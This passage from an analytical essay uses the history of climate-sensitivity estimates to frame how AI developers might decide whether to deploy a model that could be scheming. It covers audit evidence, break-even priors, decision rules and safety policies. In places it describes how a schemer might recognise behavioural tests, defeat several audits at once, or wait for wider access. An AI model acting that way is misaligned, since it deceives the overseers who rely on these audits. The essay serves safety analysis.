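Adding evidence also reduces the influence of the prior. Annan and Hargreaves complained that researchers had returned to a uniform prior for each new data set, then reported that the data alone could not exclude a high S. No scientist who knew about all the data sets would hold the resulting beliefs. In 2006 they combined evidence from twentieth-century warming, cooling after volcanic eruptions, and temperatures at the coldest point of the last ice age. In the blog post *climate sensitivity is 3c* (2006), they argued that these lines of evidence were essentially independent and therefore had to be combined. According to RealClimate (2006), their most likely value for S was about 2.9°C, with a 95% probability that S was below 4.5°C.

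The satellite example shows how this helps. Suppose two more measurements of λ give the same result with the same size of error. The table gives the 95% upper limit on S in three cases.

| Uniform prior for S | One measurement | Three, with half of the error variance shared | Three independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10°C | 6.9°C | 4.3°C | 2.6°C |
| 0 to 20°C | 12°C | 4.8°C | 2.6°C |
| 0 to 50°C | 34°C | 5.8°C | 2.6°C |

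With one measurement, the data are about 220 times less probable at a very high S than at the best-fitting value. With three independent measurements, they are about ten million times less probable, so where the prior ends no longer matters. If the measurements share half of their error variance, the choice of where the prior ends still moves the limit by 1.5°C. If they share all of it, the second and third measurements add no information, and the limits in the first column still apply.

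The main dispute was whether the 2006 evidence was independent. Henriksson, Arjas and colleagues (2010), in *Comment on "Using multiple observationally-based constraints to estimate climate sensitivity"*, objected that all three lines of evidence relied on climate models, which probably shared errors, for example in how much heat the ocean absorbs. When they left out the volcanic evidence, the top of the 95% interval rose from 4.9°C to 5.6°C. They also criticised Annan and Hargreaves for treating finished probability estimates as raw evidence, which added a uniform prior for each one.

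Errors shared between lines of evidence do not always widen the range of the combined estimate. Henriksson and colleagues give the example of atmospheric dust. A larger estimate of its cooling effect raises the sensitivity inferred from twentieth-century warming but lowers the sensitivity inferred from the ice age, so combining the two cancels part of any error in the dust estimate.

### The 2020 assessment

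The most thorough attempt to combine the evidence is *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, 2020), by a team of 25 scientists, including Annan and Hargreaves, working under the World Climate Research Programme. It uses the physics of individual feedbacks such as clouds, the historical temperature record, and evidence from past climates. The team estimated a quantity closely related to climate sensitivity, the warming projected from the first 150 years after a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide, because it is more relevant to the coming century and easier to obtain from climate models.

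Their baseline prior was uniform in the feedback rather than in S. They published the baseline result along with the bounds it stayed within when they changed the prior or allowed for hard-to-quantify uncertainties.

| Probability that S lies in the range | Baseline | Widest limits across the tests |
|---|---|---|
| 66% | 2.6 to 3.9°C | 2.3 to 4.5°C |
| 90% | 2.3 to 4.7°C | 2.0 to 5.7°C |

The lower end of each range moves by 0.3°C, while the upper end moves by 0.6°C for the 66% range and 1.0°C for the 90% range, so a reader can see how much more fragile the upper end still is. Sherwood and colleagues advised more caution about the 90% ranges. Their evidence was also stronger at the lower end, because all three lines of evidence were hard to reconcile with S below 2°C, whereas the strongest evidence against values above 4.5°C came from the last ice age.

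Sherwood and colleagues followed a strategy that Stevens and colleagues had published in 2016, which is to set out what would have to be true for S to be very high or very low despite the evidence, so that readers can judge how plausible those conditions are together. They also examined how the estimate of S would change if a reader dismissed an entire line of evidence. They judged the three lines largely independent, but warned that they had used climate models to interpret all of them, so an error in the models could affect more than one line.

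### The IPCC's range and later challenges

The assessment strongly influenced the IPCC's 2021 report, which gave a likely range of 2.5°C to 4.0°C and a central estimate of about 3°C, according to *Climate sensitivity: where the numbers come from*, an online explainer. Since 2013, the lower end had risen by 1°C and the upper end had fallen by 0.5°C. However, the IPCC had only "medium confidence" in the upper bound, as Marvel and Webb (2025) point out in *Towards robust community assessments of the Earth's climate sensitivity*. Anthropic's August rating of "low" did not include a separate statement of confidence.

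Researchers have since challenged both ends of the range. *Climate Sensitivity: The Most Contestable Number*, another online article, describes three of the studies. Hansen and colleagues (2023) estimated 4.8°C, plus or minus 1.2°C, mostly from the end of the last ice age, treating changes in the ice sheets as a cause of warming rather than a response to it. Cooper and colleagues (2024) adjusted the ice-age evidence to account for the geographic pattern of temperature change and estimated 2.1°C to 4.1°C. Myhre and colleagues (2025) found that climate models with low sensitivity could not reproduce the trend in the Earth's energy imbalance from 2001 to 2023.

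These disputes are mainly about how to interpret the data, so a range of priors alone would not capture them. Marvel and Webb accept that any estimate requires subjective decisions and propose a method for combining the judgements of several experts. The choice of prior still matters to people who use the estimates. In a preprint, Dorheim, Mu and colleagues measured how different priors for S widen projections of warming for 2081 to 2100.

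Curry raised a more basic objection in *Probabilistic(?) estimates of climate sensitivity* (2011). She argued that climate models are too flawed, and our knowledge too limited, for Bayesian analysis to set limits on S. She recommended imprecise methods such as belief and plausibility, which Lohn has since applied to AI catastrophe. The 2020 assessment doesn't fully answer her, since it tests only the errors its team thought of. But it does show how far each of those errors would move the estimate, which a single distribution wouldn't show.

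### Where misalignment differs

Climate sensitivity (S) is a quantity, so two scientists who start with different central values can both move towards the same answer. Whether a model is scheming is often a yes-or-no question, so an optimist and a pessimist have no intermediate value to converge on. If they agree on an audit's error rates, its result multiplies both their odds by the same factor and leaves the ratio between them unchanged.

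The evidence about misalignment is also harder to weigh. Scientists can estimate a satellite's measurement error, but researchers have measured audit error rates only for stand-ins for misalignment, such as planted behaviours and deliberate sabotage. The Earth's climate sensitivity has stayed roughly constant over the decades scientists have studied it, so evidence from the 1980s still counts, but developers replace their AI models within months, so evidence about one may not apply to the next.

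Behavioural tests, interpretability tools, reviews of training and records of real use are also more likely to fail together than thermometer records and ice-age sediments, because a model skilled at concealment might defeat several of them. As a partial remedy, the dust example suggests looking for two tests that the same skill affects in opposite ways. For example, a model better at recognising tests should do better on behavioural tests, but it might also have a stronger internal signal for "this is a test", which an interpretability tool could find.

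An audit report could still show, as the 2020 assessment did, what happens when a reader rejects one line of evidence. Suppose clean results from behavioural tests, interpretability and a review of training have likelihood ratios of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5, and their errors are independent. The table uses these invented figures to show the posterior probability of scheming for two priors.

| Evidence accepted | Prior of 2% | Prior of 20% |
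|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.18% | 2.2% |
| All except interpretability | 0.31% | 3.6% |
| All except the training review | 0.37% | 4.3% |
| All except behavioural tests | 0.61% | 7.0% |

The last row applies to readers who think a schemer would recognise every behavioural test. At an acceptance threshold of 5%, readers with a 20% prior would accept the model in every row but that one, so the developer would know that these readers' decision depends on whether the model can recognise those tests.

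## A deployment decision when the interval crosses the threshold

An acceptance threshold such as that 5% depends on what a deployer stands to gain and lose. Take a model whose deployment gains 1 unit if it is aligned and loses 99 units if it is misaligned, while withholding it gives 0. If *p* is the posterior probability of misalignment, then

**expected value of deploying = (1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × 99 = 1 − 100*p***

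Deployment is worthwhile when *p* is below 1%. In general, the threshold is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss.

Suppose the posterior ranges from 0.7% to 41%, as it did after one clean verdict from the human sabotage auditors for priors of 1% to 50%. (That verdict concerned one research transcript, so treating it as evidence about a whole model overstates what the audit showed.) Deployment is worth 0.30 units at the lower end and −40 at the upper end, so an optimist would release the model and a pessimist would not.

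### Rules for choosing with an interval

Decision theorists have proposed several rules for people whose probabilities form a set. Under the most cautious, Γ-maximin, the deployer finds each option's lowest expected value across the set and chooses the option for which that value is highest. The lowest expected value of deployment is −40, while withholding is always worth 0, so the deployer withholds.

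Minimax regret also accounts for missed opportunities. An option's regret under a given prior is the gap between its expected value and that of the best option under the same prior. The regret from releasing the model would be 40 units if the pessimist is right, and the regret from withholding it would be only 0.30 if the optimist is right, so withholding has the smallest maximum regret.

The Hurwicz rule scores each option by a weighted average of its best and worst cases. With weight α on the best case, deployment scores 0.30α − 40(1 − α). This is positive only if α exceeds about 99.3%, so almost any deployer who uses the rule would withhold the model.

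Two further rules only eliminate options. Under E-admissibility, which the philosopher Isaac Levi proposed, an option stays open if at least one prior in the set makes it the best. Under maximality, which the statistician Peter Walley defended, the deployer rejects an option only if some other option is better under every prior. Deploying is best at the lower end of the interval and withholding is best at the upper end, so both stay open under either rule.

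E-admissibility and maximality can differ when there are more than two options. For example, a badly designed limited release might gain 0.5 if the model is aligned and lose 60 if it is not. Full deployment is better than this release whenever the posterior is below 1.3%, and withholding is better whenever the posterior is above 0.8%, so the limited release is never the best option and E-admissibility excludes it. But the limited release is better than withholding at 0.7% and better than full deployment at 41%, so neither alternative is better across the whole interval and maximality keeps it.

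### How the rules choose a prior

The expected value of deploying is linear in *p*, so a weighted average of its values at two posteriors equals its value at one posterior between them. A deployer who uses the Hurwicz rule here therefore behaves like someone with a single prior. So does a deployer who considers only the worst case, because the worst case for deployment is always the upper end of the interval.

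Minimax regret has the same effect, though less obviously. Write *p*₁ and *p*₂ for the lower and upper ends of the posterior interval. The largest regret from deploying is 100*p*₂ − 1, and the largest regret from withholding is 1 − 100*p*₁. Deploying has the smaller one only if

**(*p*₁ + *p*₂) / 2 < 1%**

so the deployer acts on the midpoint of the interval.

| Rule | Posterior the deployer acts on | Equivalent prior |
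|---|---|---|
| Best worst case | 41% | 50% |
| Least regret | 21% | 27% |
| Equal mix of best and worst case | 21% | 27% |
| Mix with 99.3% weight on the best case | 1% | 1.4% |

These equivalent priors depend on the ends of the interval, which the analyst chose. The lower end hardly matters, since changing the most optimistic prior from 1% to 0.01% would lower the midpoint only from 20.9% to 20.5%. The upper end matters much more, and would have to fall from 50% to about 1.9% before least regret favoured deployment. Averaging over the priors with fixed weights also produces a single prior, but the analyst at least has to state the weights.

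E-admissibility and maximality do not require the deployer to choose a single prior, but when the interval crosses the threshold they permit both deploying and withholding the model. Levi proposed choosing among the permitted options by their worst cases, which makes the decision depend on the pessimist's prior again. A deployer could instead keep things as they are, which would mean withholding an unreleased model but leaving an identical one in service if customers already had it.

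### The break-even prior

The deployer can avoid choosing a prior by working backwards to the one at which the decision changes. For a clean audit,

**break-even prior odds = threshold odds / likelihood ratio**

The 1% threshold is equivalent to odds of 1/99, or 0.0101. Dividing by the clean verdict's likelihood ratio of 0.70 gives prior odds of 0.0144, which is a prior probability of about 1.4%. Given these gains and losses, anyone whose prior was below 1.4% should deploy, and anyone whose prior was above it should not.

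Without an audit, the break-even prior would have been 1%, so the clean verdict changes the decision only for people whose priors lie between 1% and 1.4%. An audit with a likelihood ratio of 0.1 would have raised the break-even prior to 9.2%, and a ratio of 0.01 would have raised it to about 50%.

The stakes affect the break-even prior at least as much as the audit does.

| Loss if the model is misaligned | Acceptance threshold | Break-even prior after one clean verdict |
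|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | 14% |
| 99 | 1% | 1.4% |
| 999 | 0.1% | 0.14% |

### Reverse-Bayes analysis in medicine

Medical statisticians call this reasoning reverse-Bayes analysis. In 1950, the statistician I. J. Good suggested working back from a conclusion to the prior, and Robert Matthews developed the idea for clinical trials in *Why Should Clinicians Care about Bayesian Methods?* (2001). Matthews starts from a trial that has found a statistically significant benefit and asks how sceptical a person would have had to be beforehand to remain unconvinced.

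The sceptic's prior is a bell curve centred on no effect. If the trial's 95% confidence interval runs from *L* to *U*, the sceptic is only just unconvinced when 95% of that prior lies between −*S* and *S*, where

**S = (*U* − *L*)² / (4√(*UL*))**

In an invented trial, a drug lowers blood pressure by 5 points, with a confidence interval of 1 to 9. *S* is then 64/12, or 5.3 points. A doctor who already thought effects above 5.3 points were implausible would update to a range of 0 to 6.4, and could still believe that the drug does nothing. A doctor who was open to larger effects would accept the result. Each reader can then decide whether the first doctor's scepticism is reasonable for this type of drug.

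Leonhard Held's *Reverse-Bayes Analysis of Two Common Misinterpretations of Significance Tests* (2013) applied the method to a yes-or-no question, which is closer to the deployment case. Held asked what prior would make it true that a p-value is the probability of no effect, as people mistakenly believe. For a p-value of 0.05, a standard bound puts the likelihood ratio for "no effect" at 0.41 or more. A posterior of 5% then requires a prior of at most 11%, so the researchers would need to have been at least 89% sure of the effect before the trial.

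Held, Matthews and two colleagues reviewed such methods in 2022 and presented them as a response to the problem of choosing a prior. The medical versions usually work back from a conventional level of credibility, such as 95%, whereas an audit report would work back from the deployer's acceptance threshold, which has to be justified separately.

### Reporting the break-even prior in place of the interval

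The 1.4% figure has a practical advantage over the interval of 0.7% to 41%, because nobody can move it by adding or removing priors. Comparing it with the 1% that applied before the audit also shows how much the audit contributed.

It also suits a divided audience. A board member only has to judge whether their prior for misalignment is above or below 1.4%, without defending an exact figure. People who disagree about whether that prior should be 5% or 30% might agree at once that it is above 1.4%.

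But the break-even prior doesn't show how much a reader on the wrong side of it would lose by deploying, and the interval does. For two readers with priors of 2% and 50%, the posteriors after a clean verdict are 1.4% and 41%, and the expected losses from deploying are 0.4 and 40 units. Neither should deploy, but only the second has reason to be alarmed by a colleague who wants to go ahead.

The break-even prior is also less precise than a single figure suggests. The audits of the sabotage transcripts were few and correlated, and they were consistent with likelihood ratios from 0.42 to 1.15. As the likelihood ratio rises across that range, the break-even prior falls from 2.3% to 0.87%. Leaving out the range would avoid false precision about the prior but introduce it about the audit.

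Readers may also compare the break-even figure of 1.4% with the wrong number. For example, Greenblatt's 0.5% for scheming is lower, but it already reflects some testing, so it's closer to a posterior than a prior. Reporting the break-even figure also doesn't stop a developer from declaring a prior of 1%.

These objections are reasons to print the break-even prior with its own range, the assumed gains and losses, and the posterior for a few named priors, but not to leave it out. A board can use it to see which part of the experts' disagreement matters for the decision.

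### When a wide interval is informative

An interval's width doesn't affect the decision when the whole interval lies on one side of the threshold. After a flag, the range would have been 1.6% to 61%. That is wider than the range after a clean verdict, but it lies entirely above the 1% threshold, so everyone in the group would withhold the model.

When the interval crosses the threshold, we can still calculate what evidence would settle the decision. To raise the lower end to 1%, new evidence needs a likelihood ratio of at least 1.44. A flag from a second auditor of the same quality would be enough, since its ratio is 1.57. To lower the upper end to 1%, the ratio must be no more than 0.0145, but a second clean verdict has a ratio of 0.70. A second audit like the first could therefore persuade the optimist to withhold the model, but not the pessimist to release it.

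In its August report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than it believes, which would make a clean audit weaker evidence. If a developer also reported the posterior for that case, readers could see whether better tests of evaluation awareness could change the deployment decision or only refine the risk estimate.

When there are more than two options, a wide interval can also change which one is best. A limited release, to a few customers under close monitoring, might gain 0.3 if the model is aligned and lose 1 if it is not. After the clean verdict, full deployment is then best for priors below about 1.0%, limited release for priors between 1.0% and 30%, and withholding for priors above 30%. A group whose priors span 1% to 50% now disagrees only about whether the prior is above 30%.

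The rules now lead to different choices. Withholding still has the best worst case, because limited release could be worth −0.23. But limited release has the smallest maximum regret, 0.23 units compared with 0.30 for withholding. Under the Hurwicz rule, limited release beats withholding once the best case has a weight of about 45%, far below the 99.3% that full deployment needed.

All of this depends on the loss of 1, which assumes that monitoring and access limits contain nearly all the harm. Because a schemer may wait for wider access, the developer would also have to treat the later full release as a new decision.

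### Is another audit worth its cost?

Further audits cost money and delay the release, so another audit is worth doing only if its result could change the deployer's decision. Its value is the expected value of deciding after seeing the result, minus the expected value of deciding now.

The optimist, whose prior was 1%, now has a posterior of 0.70% and would deploy, for an expected value of 0.302. A second, independent audit by the same kind of auditor would lead the optimist to deploy after a clean verdict and withhold after a flag. There are two terms to calculate:

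- The model is aligned and passes: 0.993 × 0.653 × 1 = 0.649
- The model is misaligned and passes: 0.0070 × 0.455 × 99 = 0.314

The difference is 0.334, so the second audit is worth 0.334 − 0.302, or about 0.03 units. For the pessimist the audit is worth nothing, because neither verdict would bring the posterior below 1%. The next table gives the value of three possible audits, in units of the benefit from deploying an aligned model.

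| Second audit | Could change the decision for priors of | Value at a prior of 1% | at 10% | at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same auditors (miss rate 45%, false alarms 35%) | 0.9% to 2.0% | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| Miss rate 5%, false alarms 5% | 0.08% to 22% | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Miss rate 1%, false alarms 5% | 0.07% to 58% | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.15 |

Repeating the first audit is pointless for nearly everyone in the group. The best audit in the table is worth at least 0.15 to every one of them, so they should all agree to buy it at any lower price, even though they disagree about deployment. The wide interval is therefore enough to decide whether to buy that audit at such a price.

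Any delay to a model's release counts against the value of an audit. In late November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and postponed the early training of its next one from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented the extra six weeks as a proactive step, not a response to a particular risk, and acknowledged "costly delays". If a model's benefit accrued evenly over a year, a six-week delay would lose at most about 0.12 units. That is more than the repeated audit is worth to anyone with a prior of 1%, but less than the best audit is worth even to the pessimist.

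No audit has been shown to detect scheming with a miss rate as low as 1%. The lowest miss rate on planted behaviours in *AuditBench* was about 13%, on the easiest kind of model. The table also assumes that the two audits err independently, and shared blind spots would lower every figure in it. A developer can still use such a calculation to set a target. An audit team needs a miss rate well below 5% to be useful to people whose prior was 50%.

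### The case against imprecise probabilities

Some philosophers think that nobody should have an interval prior in the first place. Adam Elga argues in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010) that people with imprecise probabilities have no good way to handle a series of bets. He describes two bets on some proposition H, offered one immediately after the other:

- Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false.
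- Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false.

Taking both bets guarantees a profit of $5. Anyone with a single probability for H will accept at least one of them, because A is favourable below 60% and B is favourable above 40%. But for someone whose probability runs from 10% to 80%, each bet might be unfavourable. They refuse both under the best-worst-case rule, and may refuse both under the permissive rules. Refusing both means giving up a guaranteed $5, which Elga thinks a rational person would never do.

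A developer that uses a permissive rule for a series of decisions might keep one model in service because its risk could be as low as 0.7%, then hold back a similar model with the same interval because its risk could be as high as 41%. It can defend each decision with a prior from the interval, but no single prior justifies both if the stakes are the same.

Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele reply in *Should Subjective Probabilities Be Sharp?* (2014) that Elga demands too much of rational choice over time. They argue that a person with imprecise probabilities can still make reasonable sequences of decisions. Someone who knows that both bets are coming can rule out refusing both, because accepting both is better whether or not H is true. The reply is weaker when the second bet is unexpected, as it often is for developers.

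Roger White's objection, in *Evidential Symmetry and Mushy Credence* (2010), concerns learning. A friend knows whether some proposition is true, and you have no idea. The friend takes a fair coin, writes the correct answer ("true" or "false") on the heads side and the incorrect one on the tails side, and covers the heads and tails markings. The coin lands with "true" facing up, so it landed heads if the proposition is true and tails if it is false. If your probability for the proposition was the whole interval from 0 to 1, your probability that the coin landed heads must now be that interval too. White finds it absurd that seeing the result should make you give up your probability of 1/2 that a fair coin landed heads.

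This is dilation, and it can give a deployer a reason to avoid an audit. With a prior of exactly 20% and a miss rate anywhere from 10% to 100%, the posterior could be as high as 28% after a clean verdict and 39% after a flag. If deploying an aligned model gains 1 unit and deploying a misaligned one loses 3, the threshold is 25%, and deploying before the audit has an expected value of 0.2 units. A deployer who goes by the worst case would withhold the model after either verdict, and so would give up as much as 0.2 units to avoid seeing the audit, even if it were free.

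James Joyce accepts dilation in *A Defense of Imprecise Credences in Inference and Decision Making* (2010). He compares an imprecise state of mind to a committee whose members each have precise probabilities. Every member learns something from the result, but they disagree about which conclusion it supports. On this view, your confidence in White's coin was reasonable while it was in the air, but seeing the word "true" ties the coin to a question about which you know nothing.

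*Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) discusses the conflict over evidence. A deployer can avoid it by choosing a complete plan before the verdict arrives. The example has four plans. Deploying regardless of the verdict is worth 0.2 at every miss rate, and never deploying is worth 0. Deploying only after a clean verdict could be worth as little as −0.08, and deploying only after a flag could be worth as little as −0.26. A deployer who goes by the worst case would choose the first plan and keep to it. The audit then does no harm, but it doesn't help either, because the deployer doesn't know how to interpret its verdict.

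An AI developer therefore has good reason to write down, before commissioning an audit, which decision each possible verdict would lead to. The plan prevents the developer from changing its rule after seeing the result. It also shows when an audit would be useless because every verdict would lead to the same decision.

The economist Charles Manski argues for reporting intervals in policy analysis. In *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (2011), he criticises analysts who publish exact predictions that depend on assumptions they can't support. One of his examples is scoring US legislation with a single figure for its effect on the budget ten years ahead. Stronger assumptions give narrower conclusions but make those conclusions less credible. A developer that reported a posterior of 0.35% because it had picked a prior of 0.5% would be making the same mistake, even if its arithmetic were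 correct.

Manski often favours least regret as a decision rule, and points out that a planner facing uncertainty can spread the risk by giving a new treatment to only some of the population. In the original deployment example, if gains and losses both grew in proportion to the number of users, least regret would favour releasing the model to about 0.75% of them, but this would lower the maximum regret only from 0.302 to 0.300. The assumption that losses grow in proportion is also doubtful, because one copy of a schemer with the right access might do most of the damage that a million copies could.

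Elga and White's arguments are stronger against rules for acting on an interval than against reporting one. A developer can publish the range of posteriors, with the prior behind each end, and still choose a single prior when it has to decide. Using a single prior keeps it from refusing free money or free evidence, and publishing the range lets readers see how much depended on its choice. Elga and White don't explain how the developer should choose that prior, and another developer with the same evidence could choose a different one.

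### What current rules ask of a developer

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risk "below acceptable levels". It has since changed this approach because it thinks one cautious developer could fall behind less cautious ones and leave the world less safe.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to analyse the "remaining absolute risk" of each threat after safeguards, and to explain whether the benefits justify the risks it has identified. It recommends that all developers of highly trusted AI systems make a "strong argument" that these systems will not carry out sabotage that greatly and irreversibly raises the odds of a global catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet that standard itself but does not guarantee it.

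The comparison of benefits with risks has the same form as the example with 1 and −99, but without figures the reader can't calculate a threshold. A developer also can't tell from the word "strong" which prior to use. An argument that would convince someone with a prior of 1% might not convince someone with a prior of 20%, and the policy lets Anthropic decide whose prior counts. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether the assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report if a decision to proceed relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose similar risks anyway.

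thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that version 3.0 of the policy has no gate that a model must pass before release. Anthropic promises a good argument, and then "They decide what is a good argument." He adds that a company can always produce an argument that convinces itself if the release matters enough. A published break-even prior would not remove that problem, but it would make such self-persuasion easier to spot, since outsiders could ask who at the company really has a prior below it.

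Anthropic does use a more cautious test for when to pay attention. The industry recommendation on misalignment applies once it is "plausible" that a system could carry out such sabotage. This resembles a worst-case rule, because one credible assumption is enough to trigger it. When the interval is wide, it makes sense to set a low bar for starting an assessment and a high bar for accepting its result, because an unnecessary assessment wastes some staff time, while wrongly accepting a result could do much more harm.

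Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how hard it is to apply even a fairly specific test. Part of it requires AI progress at double the earlier rate. In November, METR reviewed Anthropic's August report and agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the test for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, concluded from METR's evidence that Anthropic had already met it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). All three were looking at much the same facts, and the uncertainty spanned the threshold.

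The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) deals with this uncertainty more directly. Developers can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories with the most capable models must set acceptance criteria in advance, with measurable tiers of risk, and justify them. They must add a safety margin that allows for uncertainty about the sources of risk, the assessments and the safeguards. They may proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable.

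The code leaves the size of the margin to the developer. In the deployment example, a fivefold margin would lower the threshold from 1% to 0.2% and the break-even prior from 1.4% to about 0.29%. A developer could also set the margin by requiring the whole interval to lie below the threshold. The most pessimistic prior would then determine the margin, which gives the developer a reason to leave that prior out. A fixed factor chosen before the audit is harder to manipulate, but it need not reflect how uncertain the estimate is.

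The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to ensure that the residual risk is acceptable. As van Lier and colleagues point out, neither the Act nor the risk framework of the US standards agency NIST fully defines "acceptable". Writing about autonomous robots, they propose that residual risk must be limited, justified and open to revision.

They do not call a risk "limited" just because the product of probability and harm is low. The assessor must also consider how many people are exposed, how vulnerable they are, whether the harm is reversible and whether small risks could accumulate. They also say that a low probability does not make a catastrophic or irreversible harm acceptable. On that view, if the loss of 99 represents a catastrophe, the 1% threshold is a mistake and no prior above zero would justify deployment on the numbers alone. A strict reading would rule out nearly every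 powerful technology, but a milder one, which also requires that the developer be able to contain or undo the harm, would favour the limited release.

Whether deployment is justified depends on who bears the risk and who has the power to accept it. The example treated the gain of 1 and the loss of 99 as if they belonged to the same party. If the developer receives the whole gain but bears only a tenth of the loss, its private threshold is 9.2% and its break-even prior is about 13%. The clean audit raised the break-even prior from 1% to 1.4%, so in this example it depends far more on whose losses count than on the audit.

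The third condition, that the assessment stay open to revision, suits a decision made under a wide interval. A developer that releases a model without a precise posterior should say what evidence would make it withdraw the model, and keep the ability to withdraw it. Van Lier and colleagues recommend introducing such systems in stages, with the option to stop at each one. A patient schemer may show no signs of misalignment in the early stages, so the developer should base its withdrawal conditions partly on evidence the model can't control, such as a newly discovered flaw in the audit or a failure in a sibling model.
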